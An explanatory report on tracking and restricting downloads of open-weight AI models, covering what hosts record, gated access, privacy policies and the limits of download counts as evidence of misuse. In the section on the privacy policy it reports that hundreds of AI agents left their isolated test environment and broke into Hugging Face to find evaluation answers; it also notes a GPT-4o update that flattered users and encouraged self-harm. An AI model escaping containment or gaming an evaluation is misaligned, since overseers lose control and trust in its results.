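# Tracking and Restricting Downloads of Open-Weight AI Models

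## What does it mean to monitor an open-weight model through its downloads?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights the public can download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone with the weights and hardware that can run them can use the model without an account, anyone's permission, or the involvement of the company that trained it. Some researchers and developers have therefore turned to the download, when someone other than the user can still learn who is obtaining a model or decide who may.

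People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that Meta's Llama models carry restrictive licence conditions and come with the code for running the model but not for training it. The missing training code matters to scientists who want to reproduce a model, but it matters little for monitoring because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model.

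Interest in monitoring downloads comes mostly from concern about misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. But open weights also let outside researchers test a developer's claims and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, so any check on downloads affects these users too.

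### From the developer to a private machine

The language model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how open-weight models usually reach downloaders. OpenAI, the developer, trained the model and decided to publish its weights. A third party, called the host, then stores the model files and serves them to downloaders. The largest host is Hugging Face, and Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from there at over 3 million a month.

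*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that Hugging Face held over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023 and describes the site as a possible "chokepoint" for AI policy. Three years later, Nvidia's chief executive put the totals at more than 3 million models and 18 million users in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced the chip company's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The US Department of Justice has since asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027.

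When someone downloads a model, the host sends the files and can keep a record of the request. After that, the copy runs wherever the downloader puts it. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), training the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models cost an estimated $1.7 million to $3.4 million. The finished weights took up about 129 gigabytes and fitted on two data-centre chips, which anyone could rent for about $4 an hour in total. The biggest current models need much more hardware. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

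Many people who download a model change it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), merge it with another model, or compress it to fit a smaller machine. They can then upload the result, called a derivative, for others to download. One of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023 was a Facebook speech recogniser that a Brazilian doctoral student had fine-tuned and posted. A download of a derivative is recorded only on the derivative's page, so even on a single host, the original developer's page leaves out downloads of versions that other people posted.

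### What the provider of a closed model can see

A closed model stays on its provider's computers. Users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another), and the provider runs the model and returns the answer. Every request therefore reaches the provider linked to an account. The provider can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse, and slow or suspend accounts. If a customer wants to fine-tune the model, the provider can inspect the training examples first.

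The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that the company cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

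Tse and colleagues note that even providers of closed models have only a limited view of what customers do with the answers, and that customers have overridden safeguards through fine-tuning services. Still, a closed-model provider observes the model in use, while a host of open weights sees only that someone has downloaded the model.

The download matters because it is the last step for which the downloader needs somebody else. The downloader has to get the files from a host's servers, but can then run the model on a machine disconnected from the internet. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on the law against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, considers a regulator who wants to know how widely people use an open-weight model to make such images. The regulator has to work from indirect signs: where the model is hosted, who downloads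 it, how people modify and redistribute it, and what its shared outputs look like. After the download, a person who keeps both the modified model and the images private leaves no such signs.

The download record covers only copies that came from the host. Passing the files to a colleague on a hard drive generates no request, so that copy is not recorded.

### Recording and restricting

The same terms are used for two different proposals, recording who downloads a model and restricting who may download it. Seger and colleagues, for instance, discuss a "know-your-customer" rule, a term borrowed from banking, under which developers must both vet possible recipients and keep a record of them. The word "gated" on Hugging Face is similarly ambiguous. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on that site, found that users often get through a gate by simply agreeing to share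 a username and email address with the model's author, while other gates ask for more information or for agreement to particular terms. The simplest gates record who requests a model but turn nobody away.

A developer can also restrict downloads without tracking them. For example, it could check whether each applicant works at a university, approve those who do, and then delete all the applications, leaving no record of who was given access.

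Recording who downloads a model can deter misuse, because people who have given their real names have more to lose. Gorwa and Veale suggest that making downloaders identifiable might also help shift responsibility for harm on to them. But they point out that hosts did not verify the contact details people entered, and they wonder whether the process was closer to "friction theatre". A record deters people who believe it can be traced to them, and those who planned to misuse the model and gave a false name are the least likely to believe that.

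Records can also give investigators a lead. If police already suspect a person, a download record may show that the person obtained a particular model, and when. Identifying suspects from download records alone is much harder. If a model has 3 million downloads a month, investigators need other evidence to narrow the list of people who downloaded it. Download records also don't show what people did with the model afterward. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* states that steps before download can record who obtains a model but cannot enforce any constraint on what that person does with it.

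The least discussed use of a download record is to warn users when a developer finds a flaw in a model after release. Seger and colleagues note that users of ordinary software are often unaware that they are running an outdated version. A model developer with a contact list could at least tell users that their version is outdated, though they might not act on the warning. Users welcome a fix that protects them, but a safety fix often removes something the model used to do, and a user who liked that ability has a reason to keep the old version. A contact list therefore helps most with flaws that endanger the people who hold the model, and hardly at all when those people are the source of the danger.

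Restricting downloads is meant to keep some people from getting a model. An open release, Tse and colleagues write, has "no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others", so it reaches casual users, skilled programmers, professional teams and state-sized organisations on the same day. Approving downloads one by one adds such a mechanism at one point in the distribution chain, but a single approved person can undo the exclusion of thousands by passing the files on. The people who receive them may not need much skill to use the model without its safeguards, because Tse and colleagues describe how a capable team can strip these out and release the result for ordinary users to download and run.

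Even a restriction that eventually fails delays access, and delay may be the more realistic aim. During the delay, defenders can look for the vulnerabilities that the model would help an attacker find, and the developer can watch how a small group uses it. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 this way, citing the model's potential for both beneficial and harmful use. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. The company then widened access and opened an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

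Recording and restricting downloads also have different drawbacks. Recording reduces privacy, and a more reliable record reduces it further because it has to tie an account to a real identity. Restriction reduces access. Seger and colleagues worried that developers swamped with applications would favour people they already knew, or those whose work suited their commercial interests, and suggested that an independent body might mediate instead.

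### Where gated download sits between closed and open

A report described by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, sets out seven levels of access to a model: fully closed, publication of a paper only, two kinds of API access, gated download, non-gated download and fully open. In a gated download, users can fetch the files only after they log in, share their details and are approved, either by a person or automatically. The report describes gating as a way to give developers some traceability and downloaders some accountability. The levels that matter most for monitoring compare as follows.

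| Release option | Who can obtain the weights | What the developer can still see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nobody outside the developer | All use, since it is internal |
| API access | Nobody outside the developer | Each request; can suspend accounts or withdraw the model |
| Gated download | Approved people | Who received a copy from the host; can refuse new applicants |
| Non-gated download | Anyone | At most, what the host records and shares |
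| Fully open | Anyone, together with the code and training data | At most, what the host records and shares |

Strictly speaking, a model that only approved people can download is not open-weight. The usual definition, which both Casper and colleagues and Tse and colleagues adopt, requires the weights to be publicly available, and weights reserved for a few hundred vetted laboratories are not. If approval is automatic and open to anybody with an email address, the public can still get the weights, so the model remains open-weight even though users must sign in.

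The label can mislead about control, though. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) draws the critical line at the point where weights become public. Zhang says that developers of models on the closed side can still update safety filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down. A gated download is closed by this definition, but once an approved recipient has a copy, the developer has none of these controls over it, and the recipient can use it as they would an open model.

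### How the proposal developed

Seger and colleagues gave an early and fairly complete proposal for gated download in 2023. They argued that some highly capable models expected soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and looked for other ways to obtain the benefits of openness, including gated download. It would serve outside auditors, trusted research partners and companies building products on a model, all of whom might need the weights themselves. Developers would look into each recipient's proposed use, past activities and funding, and would put a unique fingerprint in each copy where feasible. Seger and colleagues stressed the risk of a leak. They treated gating as a substitute for open release, with access limited to a small number of recipients chosen by the developer.

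Gorwa and Veale approached the subject by asking what a hosting site should do about harmful uploads. Their opening case is GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned in 2022 on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and then put on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive at first suggested that the model might stay up with more disclaimers and without the feature that let visitors try it in the browser. Staff then looked for a licence or gate that would limit the model to research, though a gate controls who can download a model, not how they use it. They could not find one, and the company blocked access altogether.

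By 2026 the idea had become a standard item on lists of safeguards, and its role had changed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends "verified-access programs" that let only credentialed researchers download models that exceed safety thresholds but offer clear scientific benefit. Most other models could stay open. Casper and colleagues treat gated access as one possible stage before a full open release, when a developer can observe unexpected uses and still change its plans. They list know-your-customer methods separately, among non-technical approaches that they consider important but outside the scope of a paper about machine-learning research. On that view, deciding whom to trust with a model's weights is a job for developers, hosts and lawmakers more than for engineers.

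## What can a host record about the people who download a model?

For most open-weight models, a host records the machine that requested the files but learns little about the person using it. Clubic, a French technology news site, reports that Hugging Face lets anyone download most of its models without creating an account. When someone downloads a model anonymously, the host can record their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), a rough location based on that address, the time, and the name of the software that made the request. If the user is logged in, the host can also record their account and its email address. If the model is gated, the developer also receives the logged-in user's details, sometimes including a birth date and an employer.

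### What each step of a download leaves behind

Hugging Face starts recording data about people who browse its website when they open the first page. ConductAtlas' *Automatic Collection of Session, IP, and Device Data*, an entry in an independent archive of companies' terms, quotes the relevant clause of Hugging Face's privacy policy. Under that clause, the company automatically records the date and location of the session, the IP address, information from cookies (small files that let a website recognise a browser later), and the device's type, model, operating system and browser. ConductAtlas interprets the clause as also covering visitors who have not logged in.

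The model sits in a repository, a folder that holds the weights, often split across several large files, along with settings and a description. A visitor can download the files one by one, but many people run a program that fetches the whole folder. For each file, the program may first send a HEAD request for details such as the file's size. It then sends a GET request for the contents. The host often redirects the program to a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers in many places that keep copies of files so that people can fetch them from nearby.

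Every response from the host includes a status code. Code 200 means the server is sending the whole file, and 206 means it is sending part of it. Codes 302 and 307 redirect the program to another address, and 304 means the file has not changed since the program last requested it. One person downloading one model can therefore fill dozens of lines in the request log, so a host needs rules for turning requests into a download count.

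Some software contacts the host to check for a newer version each time it loads a model from disk. The host logs this check even if the software downloads no weights. A log entry weeks or months after the original download suggests that a machine was still using the model. The host gets no entry if the machine is offline or its owner has switched the check off.

If the user has logged in, the requests also identify their account. A browser does this with a cookie, and a program does it with an access token, a string of characters that the user generates in their account settings and that takes the place of a password. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models* tells users to apply for access to a gated model in a browser and then give their scripts a token. For other models, a token is optional.

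### What the developer receives

Hugging Face passes on only part of this record to the organisation that published the model. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, organisations on the paid Team and Enterprise plans can export a spreadsheet showing each repository's daily downloads and running total, with one row per repository per day. A sample row lists 4 downloads of a small model called CodeBERTa on 22 January 2021. The developer cannot tell whether four people downloaded it or one person downloaded it four times, because these figures include repeat downloads.

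Customers on the most expensive plan, Enterprise Plus, can pay extra for the request log itself. Hugging Face has to set up a separate export, and customers have to analyse the data themselves. Each line of the log covers one request and has ten fields. The table shows an invented request from a build server, a machine that automatically assembles and tests software, which a German company rents in a Dublin data centre.

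| Field | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When the request arrived | 17 November 2026, 02:14:09 UTC |
| status | The host's answer, as a code | 200 |
| method | The kind of request | GET |
| repoName | The publisher and the repository | example-lab/example-model |
| repoType | Model, dataset or space (an app on the site) | model |
| hashedUserId | A scrambled account ID, if the user logged in | 7c1e…a94 |
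| hashedIp | A scrambled IP address, if the user did not log in | (empty) |
| country | A country code | IE |
| region | A region or city | Dublin |
| userAgent | The name that the software gives for itself | A Python download library |

None of the ten fields shows which file somebody requested. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a counting rule that sorts requests by file path, so Hugging Face's own records do include this information. When a repository holds several versions of a model, such as a full-size one and a compressed one, a developer cannot tell from the ten fields which version somebody downloaded. A request for a short settings file can also look the same as a request for the weights.

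The developer receives the user ID and IP address only as hashes. A hash function turns any input into a string of characters. The same input always produces the same string, but no formula can recover the input from the string. A developer can therefore see that one account made 40 requests in March without learning whose account it was.

Each line has either a hashed account or a hashed address, but not both, so someone who downloads a model once anonymously and once while logged in looks like two people. Ten colleagues who download it anonymously through the same office connection look like one person, unless their software reports different versions.

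Hashing also hides an address less well than Hugging Face's term "non-reversible" suggests. IPv4, the older and still common kind of IP address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A developer who knew the exact hashing method could hash all of them within minutes and find the one that matches the string in the log. Hosts can prevent this by mixing a secret value into each address before hashing it. *Publisher Analytics* does not specify whether Hugging Face does so.

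The host computed the hash from the real address, so it doesn't need to reverse the hash, and its privacy policy allows it to record the address. It is unclear from the documentation whether Hugging Face keeps the real address with each download request after hashing it, which is what an investigator would most want to know.

### What a gated download adds

The developer of a gated model can export a list of everyone who has asked for access. The list includes each person's username, the full name on their account, their email address, the time of the request, and whether the request is pending, accepted or rejected. A newer version of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also lists the time of the decision.

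The developer can add questions to the form, using text boxes, tick boxes, dates, menus and a list of countries. Hugging Face's sample form has fields for company, country and intended use, and a box that users tick to agree to non-commercial use only.

Meta asks for considerably more on its own website, where the *Request Access to Llama Models* form requires a legal first and last name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. Applicants must give the organisation's full name "with all corporate identifiers", and Meta warns that those who don't follow the instructions may be denied access.

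The request form for Llama 3 on Hugging Face opens with Meta's licence agreement. A test copy of Meta's form on the site has fields for name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, the last chosen from a menu that includes student and reporter. The applicant must also agree that Meta will collect, store, process and share the answers under its privacy policy, so the applicant's details are subject to both Hugging Face's and Meta's terms.

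The test form has a field labelled "geo" whose type, "ip_location", is not among the five field types in Hugging Face's documentation. The type's name suggests that the site fills in the field from the applicant's IP address. If so, it is the only answer the applicant does not type or select, and Meta can compare it with the country they chose. A mismatch could mean that the applicant lied, but they could just as easily have been travelling.

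Hugging Face approves access requests for gated models automatically by default, so users can download a model without anyone having read their answers. The full name in the developer's list comes from the user's account and may be false.

A developer that holds both the access list and the request log could often match them by time and country, even though the list identifies accounts by username and the log by hashed ID. Only approved accounts can download a gated model, so if the developer approved one applicant from Norway at 14:02 and a new hashed ID started downloading from Norway at 14:05, the ID probably belongs to that applicant. This works for a model with a few approvals a day but not for one with thousands.

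The developer may hold a fuller record than the host. When Meta first released Llama 2, people applied on Meta's website. *Gated models* describes how a developer can ask for an applicant's Hugging Face username on its own form and have a script approve that account on the host. Hugging Face then knows which account got access and when, while the developer keeps the reasons for access and the personal details.

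### Who can see which record

| Record | Host | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Yes | Only hashed, for anonymous requests, in the paid log | No |
| Account that made the request | Yes, if the user logged in | Hashed in the paid log | No |
| Time, country and software of each request | Yes | In the paid log | No |
| Username, email address and form answers for a gated model | Yes, unless the developer uses its own form | Yes | No |
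| Number of downloads | Yes | Daily, on a paid plan | A total on the model's page |

The public can find out far more about people who upload models than about people who download them. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, set out to trace which models on Hugging Face descend from which, because a model that contains personal data may pass it on to its derivatives. The CNIL's *Open source AI project* relies on an open table of all the models and datasets published on the site. Each line gives the author's pseudonym and name, but the table does not list people who only downloaded the work.

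Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows an organisation's administrators how many bytes each member has downloaded and the date of their last download, but not which repositories the data came from. An administrator who noticed that somebody had fetched 500 gigabytes in a month would have to check the company's own machines to find out whether this was one very large model or a hundred small ones.

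### What the privacy policy allows

The copy of Hugging Face's privacy policy that ConductAtlas archived in 2026 is dated 28 March 2023. It describes in some detail what the company collects, but ConductAtlas found no explicit limit on how long the company keeps the data.

Hugging Face publishes time limits for some of its other records. It keeps the CDN's bandwidth measurements for 90 days. According to Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance*, the service that passes users' prompts to models running elsewhere keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, and these logs contain no user data. Neither limit applies to the log of download requests, so police who learn of a crime a year after the download cannot know in advance whether the host still has the record they need. The daily totals seem to be kept much longer, since the sample spreadsheet goes back to 2021, but they contain nothing about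 individuals.

A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *User Right to Access Personal Information* allows users to change or delete recorded information by editing their profile, or to write to the company to ask for erasure. Data-protection law affects how far the company has to comply with such requests.

Under its policy, Hugging Face reserves the right to access users' information without their consent for legitimate interests, such as keeping its services secure or complying with legal obligations. ConductAtlas' *Government and Legal Disclosure* (2026) concludes that the company can give data to law enforcement without the user's knowledge, but quotes no clause to support this. ConductAtlas also labels its main summary of the policy as written by a language model and not read by any person. The clauses ConductAtlas quotes are better evidence than its interpretations of them. The quoted clause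 on legal obligations does not specify what kind of order Hugging Face would require, or whether it would tell the user.

Hosts of ordinary software code have been more specific. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, promises in its *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* to notify users when someone requests their account information, unless the law or a court order forbids it. GitLab, a competitor, received 18 valid requests from US law enforcement in 2024 and none from other countries, according to its *Transparency Reports*. If model hosts receive similarly few, investigators have barely begun to use download records, though a code host's figures may not apply to model hosts.

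ConductAtlas also quotes a clause in the policy that lets Hugging Face give personal information to service providers, who may use it only as needed to help the company. Another clause, which matters more at present, lets Hugging Face share personal information with any business that joins its corporate group through a merger or acquisition. If Nvidia completes its purchase, this clause would let Hugging Face tell Nvidia, which publishes its own models, who has been downloading its competitors' models.

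Outsiders might also steal the records. Hugging Face tells users that it cannot guarantee absolute security, and it has already suffered a serious break-in. Clubic reports that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents left their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face to look for evaluation datasets with the answers to their exercises. Another intruder could look for the list of everyone with access to a sensitive model, which would be more valuable if the host had verified more about its users.

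### Records at other hosts

Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, also distributes Llama models. According to Meta's instruction page, *Kaggle*, downloaders must sign in to Kaggle, accept the licence on Meta's website, and then return to Kaggle to request access, which can take a few days. They must use the same email address on both sites, which links Meta's record of their name and birth date to the Kaggle account that downloads the files. Nobody can download Llama from Kaggle anonymously, though an applicant can still give a false name on both sites.

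ModelScope, a Chinese host linked to Alibaba, is closer to Hugging Face's open default. Its *Release Notes 2024-08* (2024) introduced a one-line command that downloads a complete model, and the example, for MiniCPM-V 2.6, includes no login. An anonymous download must still expose an IP address and a time to ModelScope, because a server needs an address to send files to. The release notes do not cover which of these details ModelScope keeps or for how long.

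Popular models are available from many hosts. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* names twelve companies that host or distribute Llama models, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, and says there are many others. A complete list of everyone who obtained a Llama model would require records from every host. Hashed records would be especially hard to combine. If two hosts use different hashing methods, the same address produces a different string at each, and nobody outside the hosts could tell that both strings refer to the same downloader.

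### From a log line to a person

The invented line from the German company's build server is about as informative as a line in the developer's log can be. It shows that at 02:14 UTC on 17 November, a program with a valid access token requested a file from example-lab's repository and the server started to send it. The request came from an address that a location database lists as being in Dublin.

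The download may have been automatic, so the line does not show that anybody decided to download the model that night. Companies often set their machines to fetch weights automatically. For example, Hugging Face and Dell offer software packages that contain no weights and download them each time they start, using a token from the customer's settings. A build server that works this way might download the same model every night for a year. The hashed ID belongs to the account that created the token, and the account's owner may be an engineer who set up the server and has since left the company.

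The log entry also does not show that the company received the weights. The request might have been for a settings file. Even if it was for the weights, the host sends code 200 at the start of a transfer, and the connection could have failed later. The software's name is whatever the program reports, and a user can change it. The location is that of the rented server, so a developer who sorted its log by country would count a German company as Irish.

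A token is even weaker evidence of who downloaded a model if it has been stolen. Clubic reports that attackers broke into OpenCode, an AI programming assistant, in October 2026 and took keys that developers had stored for their OpenAI and Anthropic accounts. Several developers were then billed for requests they hadn't made. If someone stole a Hugging Face token, the thief's downloads would likewise appear under the victim's account.

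When a request is anonymous, the host can try to identify the downloader only by IP address, and addresses rarely belong to one person. Everyone in a household, office or university may share one. Mobile networks give many customers the same address, and internet providers reassign addresses over time. People can also use a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic so that the host records the VPN's address instead of theirs. If they download the model to a rented cloud machine, the host records an address that leads to the company renting out the machine.

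Investigators can sometimes trace a download to a person by combining the host's records with those of other organisations. For the build server, they would ask Hugging Face for the account behind the hashed ID and for the IP address, if Hugging Face still had it. The address would lead them to the data-centre company, whose customer files would identify the German company. The German company's own logs might then show which automated job ran at 02:14 and which employee had set it up. This works only if all four records survive and each organisation hands over its part, possibly under the laws of different countries.

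The German company is easy to trace because it pays its bills in its own name and has no reason to hide. Someone who opens an account with a throwaway email address and rents a cloud machine with a stolen credit card would leave a log line with the same ten fields, but tracing it would lead investigators to the card's owner rather than the downloader.

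## What do download records show about use and misuse?

Download records are good evidence of which models are popular, but weak evidence of who uses them or what for. The record most people see is the download count on a model's page, which Hugging Face calculates from its request log. Researchers have used these counts to study both ordinary adoption and harmful models.

### How Hugging Face counts downloads

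Because one download can involve dozens of requests, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain files, called query files. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the main default is config.json, a short settings file that many programs read before they load the weights. The makers of a software library can choose a different query file for models that work with their library.

Every GET or HEAD request for a query file adds to the count, so a program can add a download just by checking for a newer version of a model it already has. Taken literally, the rule would also count a single download twice if the program sent a HEAD request for config.json and then a GET request.

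Hugging Face counts downloads differently for some formats. It counts every GGUF file, a format people often use to run compressed models on their own computers, because each file contains a complete model. A repository may offer the same model at several levels of compression, so someone who copies the whole repository adds one download for each. For diffusers, a library for image generators, Hugging Face counts the index file that the library reads. It also counts weight files in the repository's top folder, because users of other programs often download those by hand.

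The rules can also miss downloads. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, the site counts nothing when people fetch only the weights and the repository has no recognised query file. Some software makers correct for this themselves. Software Mansion's *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()* function raises the count when an app downloads one of the company's models.

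Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more conservatively than model downloads. It counts all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. The public count for models has no such grouping.

### Why a count is neither people nor use

The invented cases below assume that each download or check produces one request for each query file.

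| Invented case | Added to the count | People using the model |
|---|---|---|
| A student downloads a model once and runs it offline for a year | 1 | 1 |
| A company downloads a model once and offers it to 100,000 customers in an app | 1 | 100,000 |
| A test server loads a model 50 times a day for 30 days, checking config.json each time | 1,500 | 0 |
| A hobbyist copies a repository with eight GGUF versions and uses one | 8 | 1 |
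| A researcher fetches only the weights, and the query file is config.json | 0 | 1 |

In practice, company deployments and automated tests make it hardest to estimate use from downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open language model adoption, points out that a large deployment can count as one download if its operator never returns to the public copy. Cloud companies may also keep their own copies of popular models. Bots and automated tests inflate the count, particularly for small models. These errors vary by model, so no fixed multiplier can convert downloads into users.

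Even a model's all-time download total can fall. In June 2026 someone who recorded popular models' totals every day reported on Hugging Face's forum that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had lost 693,748 downloads in five days, or 10.4% of its total, and that two of Alibaba's Qwen models had lost 3.6% and 8.6% (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). Someone later replied that this was a known issue that the team was working on, but gave no cause.

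### What researchers learn from cleaner data

*Economies of Open Intelligence* is the most thorough study of downloads. It uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, and several of its authors work at the company. It counts at most one download of a model per user per day, which would cut the test server's 1,500 downloads to 30. It also leaves out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, since hardly anyone apart from the developer was probably using them. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models had 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total.

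Much automated traffic remained. Models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads, which the study attributes to outdated software that keeps loading them without meaningfully using them. Its example is vLLM, a program for running language models. Whenever vLLM's automatic tests run, they download OPT-125M, a small model that Meta released in 2022, only to check that the software works.

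To remove such traffic, the researchers also calculated results with a "Rolling Window Filter", which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They reasoned that a better or more efficient version usually appears within a year. The filter also excludes downloads by people who actually use older models, and it can miss old models that have been re-uploaded. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, ranks second among models supposedly created in the year to August 2025, presumably because someone had uploaded it again.

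The 2,875 models that had reached the weekly top 200 at some point received about half of all downloads, so a host that wanted to examine the most downloaded models closely would have a manageable list. But three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models received over 22% of downloads in the most recent year, and those downloads do not appear on the original developers' pages. Gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, so even a complete list of everyone who had passed through a gate would cover only that share.

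The study calls download figures "at best proxies for real usage" and recommends them for broad trends rather than precise comparisons. It did not access or keep information that identified individual users, so its data can show that a model became popular in a particular week but not who downloaded it.

Lambert and Brand worked mainly from public download counts. Since July 2025 they have recorded each public model's download total every day and treated increases as new downloads. For earlier months they used figures that Hugging Face gave them for leading developers, excluding days with abnormal spikes. They put cumulative downloads of the roughly 1,500 language models they tracked at 2.04 billion in March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Elsewhere they give a total of over 3 billion for the same models, without explaining the difference.

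The study's method works only if Hugging Face doesn't revise old totals. Its data stop in March 2026, before the drops reported in June. The authors' publication, Interconnects, has since launched a dashboard that updates daily, announced in *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*. A falling total would appear there as a day of negative downloads unless the dashboard corrects for it.

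Lambert and Brand also compared downloads with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by other companies. OpenRouter measures how much text each model processes, which is much closer to measuring use than download counts are. Both sources show Chinese models overtaking American ones, and Lambert and Brand conclude that the available measures are strongly correlated. The two sources agree less about individual developers. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, nearly half of the 2.04 billion, but models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi processed the most text on OpenRouter in January. OpenRouter's data for that month cover only the ten most used open models, and Meta's Llama models were not among them despite having 476 million downloads.

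One likely reason is that about three-quarters of downloads in the study were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Many people can run models of that size on their own machines and have little need for OpenRouter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter as a general measure because its range of models and users is limited. Neither source covers a person who downloads a model once and uses it privately, the case that matters most for misuse.

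### Faking a download count

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added instructions to run a script. On Windows computers, the script installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. In under 18 hours, the repository topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes.

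HiddenLayer, a security company, concluded that the download and like counts were "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is clearest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer doesn't explain how the attackers raised the download count, but it would have been easy under Hugging Face's rules, because they needed fewer than four requests a second, which one ordinary computer can send, and the requests did not have to fetch any weights.

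Counting one download per user per day would stop someone from inflating the total with a single computer, but not with thousands of accounts or addresses. Real victims had probably downloaded the fake model too, but the total could not show how many. Claims about harmful models have the same problem, since some of a model's million downloads may come from a script run by an uploader who wants attention.

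Likes are not a reliable check on download counts, because attackers can fake both. A genuine model can also have many downloads and few likes, for example because automated systems depend on it.

### Counting harmful models

Researchers can also search for models that people have altered for harmful purposes and add up their downloads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) did this for deepfake models, which generate realistic images of particular people. It counted 34,439 models on one hosting site that their uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 each. Most were small add-on files that adapt an existing image generator. The tag also covered less famous people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

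The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of two popular image-generator families on two hosts and labelled them by hand from their names and descriptions. They judged just over 2,000 to be deepfake models, 96% of which targeted women. They found no sign that the people depicted had consented. For ethical reasons they generated no images, so the labels reflect what uploaders wrote rather than what the models could do.

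Uploaders had reason to be vague because the first site banned suggestive images of real people. Only 77 of the 34,439 models had the tag "nude", while 4,998 had the tag "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders concealed what their models were for to comply with the rules. A search for explicit words therefore gives a minimum count at best, and stricter rules could lower that count without any change in what people do.

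Downloads show something about demand. On one host, variants whose names advertised sexual content made up 3.4% of one image generator's variants but 12.6% of its monthly downloads. These figures don't measure abuse, because many such models generate people who don't exist. A deepfake model is more clearly harmful, but a person who downloads one might make thousands of images or none. Hawkins and colleagues say the hosting sites cannot provide statistics on how many non-consensual intimate images people have made.

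Researchers disagree even about how many text models lack safeguards. In November 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported more than 6,500 models with safeguards removed. Lin, Li and colleagues had already identified 11,598 models that lacked proper safeguards in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). They could not test so many models individually, so they traced which models and training datasets each one came from and looked for signs such as being made from an unsafe model or trained on harmful examples. They then tested a random sample of 84 of the identified models and confirmed that all of them lacked safeguards, though a sample of this size could still miss an error rate of up to about 3.5%.

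Twenty-five of the 11,598 models had more than a million downloads each. One of them, with over 19 million, is a general-purpose model that its developer released without safeguards. People download such models as a starting point for many kinds of work, so its download count is weak evidence of misuse. The category includes both models that never had safeguards and models that someone deliberately stripped of them, and its total doesn't show how many downloads each kind received.

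10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted only deliberate removal of safeguards and found 12,360 repositories. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were merged models and harmful datasets. The total is more than three times the number of original models. An AI model did the sorting in a single pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

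10a Labs also looked for software built with these models, which shows use more directly than downloads do. Of 1,643 applications published as open code, the AI classifier labelled 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. 10a Labs concludes that models "disclose relatively little about downstream use" and that the applications' descriptions are more informative.

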